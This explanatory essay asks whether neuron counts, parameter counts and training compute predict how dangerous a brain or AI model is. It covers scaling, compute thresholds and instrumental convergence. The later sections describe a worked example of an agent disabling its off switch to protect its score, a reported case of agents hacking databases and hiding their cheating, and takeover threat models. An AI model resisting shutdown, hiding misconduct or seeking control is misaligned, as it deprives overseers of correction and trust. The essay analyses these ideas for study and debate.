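# Do neuron counts, parameter counts and computing power indicate how dangerous a mind or an AI model is?

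## What is being counted, and what counts as danger

The scale of a thinking system is how many parts it has, or how much work went into it. For an animal, scale usually means the number of neurons, the cells that carry signals in a nervous system. For an AI model, it means the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), the amount of training data, or the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Biologists use neuron counts to compare the intelligence of species. AI companies, forecasters and lawmakers use parameter counts and computing power to compare models, and some of them treat a large number as a sign of danger.

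Computing power is an attractive measure because a developer can work out how much a planned model will need before building it, while nobody can test what the model does until it exists. But it is a proxy, a quantity people measure in place of one that is harder to measure, and it is only distantly connected to danger. Using size to predict actual harm takes three inferences: from size to ability, from ability to aims, and from ability and aims together to harm.

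### Neurons and synapses

A neuron receives signals from other neurons through contact points called synapses, many of them on branching fibres called dendrites. When the combined input is strong enough, the neuron sends a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, along its output fibre to other cells. The usual figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain comes from a 2009 study of four men's brains. Goriely (2024) reworked the statistics in *Eighty-six billion and counting* and found that four brains are only enough to place the average between about 73 and 99 billion. The only other study he could find used the same technique on five elderly women's brains and gives 61 to 73 billion, and nobody has a good explanation for the difference.

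About 16 billion of these neurons are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that most comparisons of intelligence focus on. This estimate is even less certain. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion, and within each study some people had twice as many cortical neurons as others.

Most of the remaining neurons are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, where the most common cell type has only a handful of synapses. A pyramidal neuron, the main cell type of the cortex, can form around 30,000, according to *Unraveling Brain Microcircuits, Dendritic Spines, and Synaptic Processing Using Multiple Complementary Approaches*. Counting synapses instead of neurons therefore greatly changes each region's share of the total. Olin-Ammentorp (2025) uses a range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses for the whole human brain in *More than MACs*,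 and any AI forecast that uses the brain as a yardstick has the same tenfold uncertainty.

### Parameters, tokens and compute

A language model takes text split into tokens (words or parts of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. It computes these probabilities by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Most of its parameters set the strength of a connection between two units, and training adjusts them until the probabilities fit real text. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. The earlier Kimi K2 models have about 1 trillion.

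Many developers don't publish their models' parameter counts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates the count by testing how much factual knowledge a model holds. For four versions of Kimi K2, which all have 1 trillion parameters, the estimates range from 682 billion to 1.4 trillion. The method is precise enough to distinguish very large models from small ones, but not to make much finer distinctions.

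A model's active parameters are the ones it uses to process a given token. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small component called a router picks only a few blocks of parameters ("experts") for each token. Mixtral 8x7B has eight experts in each layer and uses two of them per token, so 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters are active. DeepSeek R1 activates 37 billion of its 671 billion. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the amount of computation depends on the active count, while memory use and the capacity to store knowledge depend on the total.

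Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that went into training. A simple rule gives a good approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is about how many operations training takes per parameter for each token. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in 2 operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about twice as many, which adds 4. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

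For a mixture-of-experts model, the rule uses the active parameter count. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model from the Korean firm SKT with 688 billion parameters, of which 33 billion are active, and about 8.5 trillion training tokens. The rule gives 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the total parameter count by mistake would give 3.5 × 10²⁵, about 21 times as high, and an error that large can put the estimate above a legal threshold.

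| | GPT-3 | A.X K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 175 billion | 688 billion |
| Active parameters | 175 billion | 33 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | about 8.5 trillion |
| Training compute (by the rule) | 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

Whether A.X K2 is bigger than GPT-3 depends on the measure. It has four times as many total parameters but less than a fifth as many active parameters, and its training used more than five times as much compute. Anyone who claims that bigger models are more dangerous therefore has to say which measure they mean.

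A given amount of training also doesn't produce the same ability every year. SKT trained A.X K2 on fewer tokens than its predecessor, A.X K1 (8.5 trillion against about 10 trillion), and reports gains of over 30 percentage points on some tests, which it credits largely to better data processing. A company's choice of tests for its own product deserves some suspicion, but getting better results from less training is typical. The compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls as methods improve, an effect researchers call algorithmic efficiency.

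Inference compute is the number of operations a trained model performs while it answers or acts. The same counting method gives about 2 operations per active parameter per token, so DeepSeek R1 uses roughly 74 billion operations for each token and 7.4 × 10¹⁴ for an answer of 10,000 tokens. If a user lets the model write ten times as much before it settles on an answer, the compute rises tenfold while the parameters stay the same. Brains don't have separate figures for training and inference compute because, as Olin-Ammentorp points out, they do not separate training from use.

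Unlike the other measures, log-perplexity, also called loss, measures a result of training. It is calculated by running the model on text it has not seen and averaging the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. If that probability is always 1/8, the log-perplexity is ln 8, or about 2.08. A lower loss means better predictions. Loss falls fairly predictably as developers add parameters, data and compute (the "scaling laws"), which is one reason people take scale seriously as a predictor. But loss is an average over all kinds of text, so nobody can tell from a loss of 2.08 whether the model can write a working computer virus.

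### Why the units do not convert

Kimi K3 has about 33 times as many parameters as a human brain has neurons, but the brain has between 36 and 360 times as many synapses as the model has parameters. Both comparisons are correct, so a writer can make the model look superhuman or weak by choosing which one to cite.

A parameter is more like a synapse than a neuron, because it typically sets the strength of one connection, as a synapse does. The closest counterpart of a neuron is a unit in the network, which *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes as only computing a weighted sum of its inputs and applying a nonlinear function. The comparison between parameters and synapses is still loose. A synapse releases its chemicals at particular moments and partly by chance, and Olin-Ammentorp concedes that equating this with a multiplication is reductive. He also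 cites an estimate that a synapse stores about 4.7 bits, whereas engineers commonly store a parameter in 8 or 16 bits.

In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) tried to measure how much a real neuron differs from an artificial one. They fed streams of input spikes to a detailed computer simulation of one pyramidal cell from a rat's cortex, and trained artificial networks to predict its output millisecond by millisecond. They first did the same with the textbook "integrate-and-fire" neuron, which sums its inputs and fires at a threshold, and a network with a single hidden unit was enough. For the realistic cell, fully connected networks failed however deep or wide the researchers made them. A convolutional network (one that slides the same filters along the time axis) succeeded with seven layers of 128 channels each.

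The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives the depth as five to eight layers and attributes it to the cell's NMDA receptors, which make its dendrites respond nonlinearly. When the researchers removed these receptors, a network with one hidden layer was enough. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, a summary from the Hebrew University's brain-science centre, equates one cortical neuron with 600 to 900 artificial ones.

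The size of the network needed to imitate a neuron depends on the network's design, so multiplying it by the brain's 86 billion neurons does not give a reliable total. The convolutional network needed about 10 million parameters. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) matched the same simulated cell with about 8,000, less than a thousandth as many, by using a design with slowly decaying memory and branch-like grouping of inputs. It remains true that a cortical neuron does far more than one artificial unit, but there is no agreed figure for how much more. The experiments also used a simulated rat cell, so they are weak evidence about the small cerebellar cells that make up most of the human count.

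Counts can mislead even when the networks being compared are of the same kind. *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (Spieler, Martius and Levina, 2026) tested networks in which the number of units, the complexity of each unit and the connections between them could be varied separately. Increasing any of these improved performance. But when the total number of parameters was fixed, networks of many very simple units and networks of a few very complex ones both did badly, and the best design lay in between. When the researchers quadrupled a layer's parameter budget, the best design moved from 512 units with 15 memory slots each to 1,024 units with 25 each. Two networks with the same number of parameters can therefore differ in ability because those parameters are divided differently, and the same may be true of brains.

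### What danger consists of

Danger is expected harm, the damage of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. It depends on four things. Capability is what a system can do when it tries or when someone directs it. Propensity is what it tends to do when it has the choice. Access is what it can reach, such as the open internet, a bank account or a laboratory. Defences are whatever can stop an attempt from succeeding.

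An example with invented numbers shows how the four combine. An AI model that can break into computers has 1,000 opportunities to do so in a year. It attempts 1% of them, has the necessary network connection in half of those cases, and gets past the target's security in 20% of the connected attempts, which results in one break-in a year. The developer then releases a larger model that succeeds 40% of the time. If nothing else changes, break-ins double. If the developer also trains the new model to attempt only 0.1% of its opportunities, break-ins fall to one every five years, even though the model is twice as capable. If the model has no network connection at all, its capability makes no difference to this kind of harm.

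An AI model's propensity for harm includes two different tendencies, because a model can do harm without any aim of its own. If a criminal uses it to attack a hospital, the aim is the criminal's, and the relevant tendency is the model's willingness to comply. The other tendency is to take harmful actions without being asked, such as breaking into a system that nobody told it to touch. Scale could affect one of these tendencies without affecting the other.

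### From scale to harm

An argument from size to danger assumes that larger systems are more capable, that more capable systems have or serve more harmful aims, and that capability and aims together produce harm in the world. Even if each of these steps holds, the argument as a whole can still be weak.

A correlation coefficient measures how closely two quantities move together, from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. Suppose scale correlates with capability at 0.8, capability with harmful aims at 0.5, and harmful aims with harm at 0.5, all respectable figures in social science. If the relations are linear and each quantity affects only the next, the coefficients multiply, and scale correlates with harm at 0.2. Scale then accounts for 4% of the variation in harm, the square of 0.2.

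When two dice are rolled and added together, each die correlates with the sum at 0.71, but the dice don't correlate with each other. Suppose the first die stands for a model's size, the second for how much hacking practice its training included, and the sum for its capability. If harm depends only on the hacking practice, then size correlates with capability and capability correlates with harm, but size doesn't correlate with harm. Two positive correlations like these guarantee a positive correlation between size and harm only if their squares add up to more than 1.

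Estimating the links separately can also understate the relation between size and harm. A company that has spent heavily on training may need to sell the model to more customers and connect it to more of their systems. Larger models would then tend to have more access, whatever their aims. So where records of harm exist, multiplying estimates for the links is no substitute for comparing size and harm directly.

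### Cause, correlation and warning sign

People who argue about scale often confuse three claims: that it causes danger, that it correlates with danger, and that it is a usable warning sign.

The causal claim is that enlarging a model raises expected harm when its training methods, release and safeguards stay the same. The correlational claim is only that, among existing systems, the larger ones are more dangerous. This could be true because rich developers build large models and also give them more tools, in which case shrinking the models but keeping the tools would do little to reduce the danger.

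Whether scale is a useful warning sign depends on how the warning will be used. Imagine 1,000 models, of which 10 are dangerous, and a size limit that flags 50 models, including 9 of the 10. The correlation between exceeding the limit and being dangerous is only about 0.4, and 41 of the 50 alarms are false. The limit is still well worth using to choose which models get a week of safety tests, but using it to ban models would remove 41 harmless products along with the 9 dangerous ones. Scale could also cause danger and still be a poor warning sign, because developers don't publish the number, as with the parameter counts of Anthropic's Claude models, or because better methods keep lowering the size at which a given danger appears.

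## Four views on what size tells us

People who argue about scale and danger mostly hold one of four views. Some think that enlarging neural networks will eventually make them dangerous. Some think that size is a poor guide even to what a system can do. Some accept that larger systems are more capable but deny that capability brings harmful aims. Others agree that size is a bad measure of danger but still want regulators to use it to decide which models to examine first. The last three views are compatible with one another.

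### Scale brings danger

Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival now depends mostly on what people do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses this comparison to explain why machine intelligence could be dangerous. According to Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* (2014), which introduces his book of that name, humans are dominant because of what their brains can do, and a machine with greater general intelligence could come to decide their fate in the same way.

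Two further claims, about brains and about networks, turn this into an argument about size. The whole argument then has four premises:

1. Humans dominate other animals because humans are more intelligent.
2. Humans are more intelligent largely because the human brain is an enlarged primate brain.
3. Artificial neural networks also become more able when developers enlarge them and train them on more data.
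4. A system more intelligent than humans could dominate humans, as humans dominate other animals.

If all four are true, large enough networks could come to dominate us.

People who defend the claim about networks often start with Rich Sutton, a computer scientist known for reinforcement learning (training by reward). In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Sutton described a pattern that recurred over 70 years of AI research. Researchers built their own knowledge of a problem into a program, which helped for a while, but then a more general method that used far more computation overtook it. The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, and also in speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton argues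 that methods that can use more computation win in the long run because computation keeps getting cheaper.

Sutton's argument is narrower than the premise people use it to support. He makes no claim about danger, and he compares different kinds of methods over decades, not larger and smaller models of the same kind. In his chess example, the computation went into searching for moves during play, which is closer to inference compute than to the size of a trained model.

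Gwern (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, goes much further. He wrote the essay after OpenAI announced GPT-3, which has 117 times as many parameters as its predecessor, GPT-2. GPT-3 could learn a new task from a few examples in its input, although OpenAI had only trained it to predict text. Gwern took this as evidence for what he calls the strong scaling hypothesis: once researchers have a design that works at any size, they can get increasingly sophisticated behaviour just by training larger networks on enough varied data. He also compares these networks to brains, saying that human brains look much like scaled-up primate brains.

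His explanation for this starts with the training task, predicting text. A model that guesses at random needs 8 bits to encode each character. This number is the model's loss, and one bit is the information in a yes-or-no choice. Learning which letters are common cuts the loss to about 5 bits, and learning to spell cuts it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, sentences start to make sense. Humans reach about 0.7. Towards the end of this process, large differences in understanding make only tiny differences to the average loss. For example, a model that guesses "he" or "she" at random does less than 0.02 bits per character worse than one that always gets the pronoun right. Gwern concludes that the last small improvements in prediction need the most intelligence, because the remaining mistakes are about things like cause and effect, or what other people know.

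He also thinks size changes how a network learns. A network tends to find easy solutions first, such as memorising examples of addition. But it can't memorise every sum in a huge collection of text, so if the network is large enough and trains for long enough, a general procedure for addition eventually does better than the memorised list.

Gwern has doubts about this argument, which he says long struck him as a kind of magic trick. A perfect text predictor would have to be intelligent, but building one might take more text than exists, or a different kind of network. He estimated that about 1,000 times more compute would reduce GPT-3's loss by roughly 30%, and he knew of nobody who could say which new abilities this would bring. *larger language models may disappoint you*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, points out that enthusiasts expect the next affordable increase in size to bring a real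 gain in intelligence largely because GPT-3 was meaningfully smarter than GPT-2. Developers have since built many larger, more capable models, but they also improved the data and the training methods, so these models don't show how much of the gain came from size.

None of this explains why an able network would want to dominate anyone, but Gwern tries to explain that too. He argues that human writing is full of people making plans and carrying them out, so a model that predicts it well must be able to imitate a planner. If someone then connects the model to a robot or a web browser, the imitation has real effects. He regards agency (the pursuit of goals through action) as a matter of degree. He thinks it could appear in large models even without training on human text, because treating a system as if it wanted something is often an efficient way to predict it. This last part is speculation,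 and he says nobody can tell in advance how much data or variety it would take.

### Size is a poor guide to ability

The most direct attack on this argument is to deny that ability follows size. The computer scientist Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues roughly as follows:

1. What a model can do depends on the quality of its data, its design, its post-training and its inference compute, as well as on its training compute.
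2. These other factors improve quickly.
3. Researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale.
4. So training compute is an unreliable guide to ability, and even less reliable as a guide to risk.

One of her examples is Aya 23 8B, a model that easily outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. She accepts that scaling has produced large gains, but she thinks companies favour it partly because a plan to train a bigger model fits into quarterly budgets and is less risky to propose than a plan to invent a better method. If she is right, the usually large size of leading models is weaker evidence for scaling than it seems, because companies have put less effort into the alternatives.

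The biologists Lars Chittka and Jeremy Niven made a similar case about animals in *Are Bigger Brains Better?* (2009). Insects with very small brains have complex social lives and can learn to sort things into categories. Chittka and Niven suggest that much of the extra tissue in a large brain repeats circuits that a smaller brain already has, which gives finer perception and more memory but not necessarily new kinds of thinking.

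People who believe in scaling can accept nearly all of Hooker's evidence. BLOOM is older than Aya 23, so the comparison shows that methods improved in between. It doesn't show what would have happened if the makers of Aya 23 had used the same methods on a much larger model. Believers in scaling reject the premise that a small model outperforming an older, larger one is evidence against the importance of size. In their view, better methods and larger size both add ability, so a developer with both will build a more capable model than a developer with only one.

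But the two sides are partly answering different questions. Predicting whether a company's next model will be more capable than its last requires knowing the effect of size when the methods stay the same. A regulator choosing a number that will stay in law for five years needs to know how much the methods will change, and Hooker's examples are the right evidence for that.

The LessWrong post *Compute and size limits on AI are the actual danger* argues that limiting an AI's size and computing power is dangerous. Its author observes that size is only weakly linked to intelligence, since apes seem smarter than elephants and dolphins smarter than blue whales, and suggests that intelligence is the ability to form abstractions, which are compressed models of the world. Good abstractions are hard to find. A system with room to grow can instead store more patterns of the kind it already has, but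 a system that can't grow has to find better abstractions to cope with anything new. The author thinks this happened to humans, whose heads can't get much bigger because walking upright limits the width of the hips.

If that is right, a legal limit on the size of AI models could be harmful. The post's example is SB 1047, a vetoed California bill covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. The author argues that under such a limit, developers would put their effort into better abstractions, which could remove the weaknesses that currently hold models back and lead to a sudden, dangerous jump in ability. The author calls the post controversial and not very well researched, and the part about human hips a "just so story".

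This argument faces several good objections. If tight limits on brain size were enough to produce abstract thought, mice should be better at it than they are. Gwern's account of learning also predicts the opposite, that small networks learn superficial solutions and large networks trained on plenty of varied data get past them. SB 1047 would have put safety duties on developers of covered models without forbidding them to build any. It would therefore have been one more cost, and according to the post, costs are already pushing developers towards efficiency. The small models in Hooker's examples improved without any legal limit.

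A weaker version of the argument still holds despite these replies. A size limit gives developers an extra reason to get more ability out of each operation, and once they know how, they or someone else can apply the same methods to a larger model. Anyone who proposes a limit should expect it to make a given ability appear in smaller models somewhat sooner.

### Ability does not supply aims

In September 2019 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador published Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*. They have no quarrel with the idea that machines could become more intelligent than people. They reject the step from intelligence to domination:

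1. Intelligence is the ability to gain knowledge and skills and use them in pursuit of a goal. It doesn't provide the goal.
2. Animals have survival instincts, and some have a drive to dominate, because natural selection favoured them.
3. AI systems did not go through natural selection.
4. So even a very intelligent AI system would have no drive to survive or dominate, and would serve whatever goals people set for it.

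On this view, intelligence is a useful adaptation, like horns or claws, and doesn't by itself make an animal want to dominate others. People associate intelligence with dominance because humans descend from violent primates, among whom cleverness helped individuals gain status. LeCun and Zador suggest that if we had descended from elephants, we might associate intelligence with cooperation instead. They think that dominance-seeking has more to do with testosterone, and that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest.

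The psychologist Steven Pinker agrees. In ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, a digest of his argument, he says that intelligence and the will to power are separate traits that happen to occur together in our species. In Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*, an extract from one of his books, he argues that an AI system designed by people could be entirely selfless. He also denies that intelligence is a single quantity that can rise without limit and solve any problem, so he sees little sense in asking when machines will exceed the human level.

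Jeff Hawkins, who studies the brain and builds AI based on it, distinguishes the neocortex, the thin outer sheet of the human brain that builds models of the world, from the older parts, which produce hunger and the fear of death. According to *Nothing to worry about in AGI*, which describes his exchange with the writer Sam Harris, he thinks engineers will copy only the neocortex because they have no use for the older parts. He accepts that such machines carry risks but denies that they threaten human existence.

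None of these writers claims that AI is harmless. In their Scientific American article, LeCun and Zador expect people to use AI as a weapon, and a more capable weapon is more dangerous. Their argument concerns only harm that a system does without anyone asking it to.

### Can aims follow from ability after all?

The standard reply consists of two claims that Bostrom sets out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve an end. A system pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with another goal.

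According to Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. For example, a brilliant machine could have the sole goal of calculating the digits of pi. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may not be able to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system with a strong desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis covers which combinations are possible, not how likely they are or how easily an engineer could build them.

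LeCun and Zador agree that intelligence doesn't supply goals. If that is right, intelligence doesn't make a system want to dominate, but it doesn't make the system kind or wise either. Bostrom argues that this holds even if there are objective moral facts, because a system could be excellent at planning and still fail to grasp them.

The instrumental convergence thesis is where they disagree. According to this thesis, certain instrumental goals help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent systems are likely to pursue them. Bostrom discusses five:

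- staying in existence, so that the system can keep working on its goal
- keeping the same final goal, so that its future actions serve its present goal
- becoming more intelligent
- getting better technology
- acquiring resources, such as energy, matter and computing power

Staying in existence can become a goal even for a system with no evolved instinct for it. In an example with invented numbers, an AI agent scores one point for each day it works, and there is a 10% chance that its operators will switch it off tomorrow. Disabling the off switch would take two days of work and so forfeit two points. If the job has 100 days left, the risk of being switched off lowers the agent's expected score by about 10 points, so a system that simply maximises its score will disable the switch. If only five days are left, the risk lowers the expected score by half a point, so the system will leave the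 switch alone. The choice depends on how far into the future the goal extends, a condition Bostrom includes in his argument.

He adds several qualifications. A program that can copy itself may have little reason to preserve any one copy. An agent may choose to change its final goal, for example to convince others that it will keep a promise. More intelligence isn't always worth the resources it uses. The sea squirt, for example, digests part of its brain once it has attached itself to a rock. Collecting resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that has no easy way to get them or has strong competitors. The argument is most convincing for an extremely capable system with no serious rivals, and much less convincing for a modest one.

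Bostrom was building on the work of the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless its designers took special care (Omohundro 2008). *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro 2016) argues that a system with the goal of playing good chess should try not to be turned off, because it can't play chess once it is off. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the robot also copies itself onto other machines and steals resources.

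His longer argument is about systems that improve themselves. Suppose a system prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will travel in circles, wasting time and fuel. A system that can inspect its own program has a reason to remove inconsistencies like this one. As it does so, it behaves more and more as if it were maximising a single score, and it will want to protect whatever determines that score. Bostrom is less sure that a system would remove every inconsistency, because doing so takes effort, and a system that doesn't expect anyone to exploit its inconsistencies may do better to leave them alone.

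Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. In the example of the off switch, a penalty of 20 points for touching it would be enough. Omohundro doubts that such fixes would last, because a system with a built-in aversion to changing its own code might write a second program and make the changes there. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests that the system feels an urge. He points out that most people fill in their tax returns without having a drive to do it.

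If Bostrom and Omohundro are right, LeCun and Zador's conclusion does not follow from their premise that AI systems did not evolve, because a system needs only a goal and enough skill at planning to adopt instrumental goals. Ability also matters more on this account, because Bostrom says a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice that an instrumental goal would help. This is the best available reason to think scale could affect a system's propensity for harm as well as its capability.

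The counter-reply is that this all assumes a system that already pursues goals in the world. Omohundro himself defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions in the world most likely to accomplish its goal. *The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018), from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, accepts that it can be useful to talk about an algorithm as if it had goals. But a chess program's goal only has meaning within the set of positions and moves that its designers gave it to search. More computing power lets it search more positions, but unplugging the computer isn't a chess move, so no amount of search will lead the program to consider it. Chess programs have been far better than any human for years, and they don't resist being turned off.

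This defeats Omohundro's example if his robot is an ordinary chess program with an arm attached. It doesn't defeat the general argument, because developers also build systems that can send emails, run code and spend money. Such a system can plan around being shut down, but that doesn't show that it pursues a stable goal. Training a model to predict text doesn't obviously give it a goal that lasts from one conversation to the next, but rewarding it for finishing long tasks might.

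An essay in Breakthrough Journal (2026) takes the sceptical side in discussing recent incidents, including one in which OpenAI's agents hacked into outside databases and covered up their cheating during a test. Its two authors, who say they have no special expertise in AI, see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. They think the agents learned these tactics in training, where undetected cheating earned a reward. But the instrumental convergence argument doesn't require volition in any deep sense. If training rewards whatever gets the task done, and concealment helps, the system can learn to conceal. The dispute therefore depends on how widely such habits carry over to new situations, and whether they become stronger or weaker as models grow.

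### A poor measure but a useful first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who work on AI regulation, accept much of the criticism of scale. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, call training compute a crude proxy for what a model can do and an even cruder one for the risk of large-scale harm. They defend its use in regulation all the same:

1. More training compute tends to mean lower loss, lower loss tends to mean greater ability, and greater ability tends to mean greater risk.
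2. Developers know the figure in advance, and outsiders such as cloud computing companies can check it.
3. Better measures of risk, such as tests of what a model can do, cost more and come later.
4. So regulators should use training compute to decide which models to look at, and better measures to decide what precautions the developer must take.

Heim and Koessler mention misaligned objectives as one possible source of risk, but they also expect more capable models to be more useful to criminals and to have more users relying on them, so that an ordinary failure does more damage. The risk in the first premise therefore doesn't depend on models having aims of their own, which makes their view compatible with LeCun and Zador's.

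They say that Hooker raises relevant challenges but pays too little attention to what thresholds are for. False alarms matter little if they only lead to a notification and some tests. But Hooker's objection still applies to the models that the filter misses, because a small model with a dangerous ability never reaches the more careful tests. She rejects the assumption that the link between compute and risk is steady enough for a fixed threshold to work, even at this first stage. She proposes a threshold that moves automatically with each year's models, combined with several other measures. Both sides want more than one measure, and they disagree mainly about whether compute alone should decide which models get a closer look.

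### Does our survival so far count against the danger?

The first view seems to make a prediction that people can already check. Language models have been better than humans at guessing the next word of ordinary text since about GPT-2, and later models do well on a huge range of other tasks. By some objective standard that doesn't favour the things humans find important, they may have passed the human level some time ago. If danger begins at that level, we should already have seen a catastrophe, and since we haven't, we should worry less.

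The logic is sound, but how much less we should worry depends on how likely the theory made a catastrophe by now. If you give the theory a 50% chance of being true, and it implies a 90% chance that models like today's would already have destroyed us, our survival should reduce your confidence in it to about 9%. If it implies only a 10% chance of catastrophe so far, your confidence should fall only to about 47%.

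Few people who worry about AI hold a theory of the first kind. Bostrom's argument requires a system that is good at planning and has enough power to carry out its plans. Predicting the next word is a different skill, and a model can be far better at it than humans while being much worse than they are at running a project for a year. Bostrom also warns that a system might cooperate only while cooperation is the best way to reach its goal. Years of peaceful coexistence with systems that had no opportunity to take over are therefore very little evidence of what they would do if they had one.

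Scaling up safely several times can lower the total risk of catastrophe while raising the risk from the next increase. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that scaling never leads to catastrophe, and you divide the other 50% equally among six tenfold increases in training compute, giving each a 1 in 12 chance of causing one. If the first three increases pass safely, the chance that scaling never leads to catastrophe rises from 1 in 2 to 2 in 3, so the total risk falls from 1 in 2 to 1 in 3. But that risk is now divided among three increases instead of six, so the chance that the next one brings catastrophe rises from 1 in 12 to 1 in 9.

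Humanity's survival may also be weaker evidence against the theory than it seems, because if a catastrophe had killed everyone, nobody would be left to observe it. Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens the evidence. Smaller harms avoid the problem because people live through them and can count them. A record of many attempted break-ins and no extinction would be evidence against the most extreme predictions, but it wouldn't be evidence that larger models are safe.

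So the survival argument counts against the claim that crossing a general level of intelligence is enough to bring disaster quickly, but it does little to weaken the claim that danger depends on a system's particular abilities, its goals, and what people allow it to access.

### Where the views part

Evidence can help to settle the disagreement on seven questions:

1. Do animals with more neurons have greater abilities? The argument that scale brings danger treats the human brain as an enlarged primate brain, while Chittka and Niven doubt that enlargement does so much.
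2. Do more intelligent animals do more harm? Bostrom's comparison with gorillas suggests that they can, while LeCun and Zador put dominance down to separate drives.
3. Does the size of the human brain indicate how much computing power a machine needs to match it? It might if the strong scaling hypothesis is right, but probably not if organisation and training matter more.
4. How well do size and training compute predict particular dangerous abilities? Heim and Koessler think well enough for a first filter, and Hooker thinks not.
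5. How quickly do dangerous abilities reach smaller models? The faster this happens, the sooner any fixed size limit goes out of date.
6. Are larger models more inclined to do harm, either on request or unprompted? LeCun, Pinker and Hawkins see no reason why intelligence alone should have this effect, while Bostrom and Omohundro give a reason to expect it in systems that pursue goals.
7. Is size good enough to use as a trigger in law, given the answers to the other six?

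## What neuron counts predict about animal abilities

Among related animals, species with bigger brains and more neurons tend to do better on tests of learning and problem-solving. Distant relatives, such as elephants and people or parrots and monkeys, are harder to compare because the result depends on which part of the brain researchers examine and how they count its neurons.

### How to count the neurons in a brain

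In stereology, the older method of counting neurons, researchers cut the brain into slices, count the cells in small sample areas under a microscope, and scale up to estimate the total. In 2005 the neuroscientists Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent introduced a quicker method, the isotropic fractionator, which turns the tissue into a uniform liquid before counting.

In *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025) estimated the number of neurons in a whale's brain. They cut half of the brain into blocks, 148 of them from the cortex, and ground each block in detergent, which breaks up the cells but leaves their nuclei floating in the liquid. Each cell has one nucleus, so counting nuclei gives the number of cells. They added a dye that makes DNA glow, shook the liquid to spread the nuclei evenly, and counted the nuclei in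 four tiny samples. They then used an antibody that sticks to the nuclei of neurons to find what share of the cells were neurons, and doubled the result to cover the other half of the brain.

Suppose a block makes 50 millilitres of liquid, and a sample of one ten-thousandth of a millilitre contains 100 nuclei. The full volume is 500,000 times the sample, so the block had 100 × 500,000 = 50 million cells. If the antibody marks 20% of the nuclei, 10 million of those cells were neurons.

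The antibody misses a few kinds of neuron, though *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* describes them as too rare to affect the totals. A bigger limitation is that the method destroys the tissue, so it can't show how the neurons were connected.

### Why a heavy brain can have few neurons

In most groups of mammals, species with more cortical neurons also have larger ones, so the cortex gets heavier much faster than its neuron count rises. Primates mostly escape this. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues give these rules, fitted to dozens of species:

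- in mammals other than primates, cortex mass grows as (number of cortical neurons)^1.58
- in primates, cortex mass grows as (number of cortical neurons)^1.09

A brain's weight is a poor guide to how many neurons it has unless you also know what kind of animal it came from. A cortex with ten times as many neurons weighs about 38 times as much in a non-primate, but only 12 times as much in a primate. At these rates, a cortex of about 2 kg would have 3.4 billion neurons in a non-primate and 35.9 billion in a primate.

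Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues counted neurons in 28 species for *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016) and found that parrots and songbirds have on average about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. The last column of this table gives the number of neurons in the cortex or, for birds, in the pallium, the comparable region. All the counts come from the isotropic fractionator.

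| | Brain mass | All neurons | Cortex or pallium |
|---|---|---|---|
| African elephant | 4,619 g | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Minke whale | 2,684 g | 57 billion | 3.2 billion |
| Human | about 1,500 g | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Squirrel monkey | 30 g | 3.2 billion | 1.3 billion |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 21 g | 3.1 billion | 1.9 billion |
| Owl monkey | 16 g | 1.5 billion | 0.4 billion |
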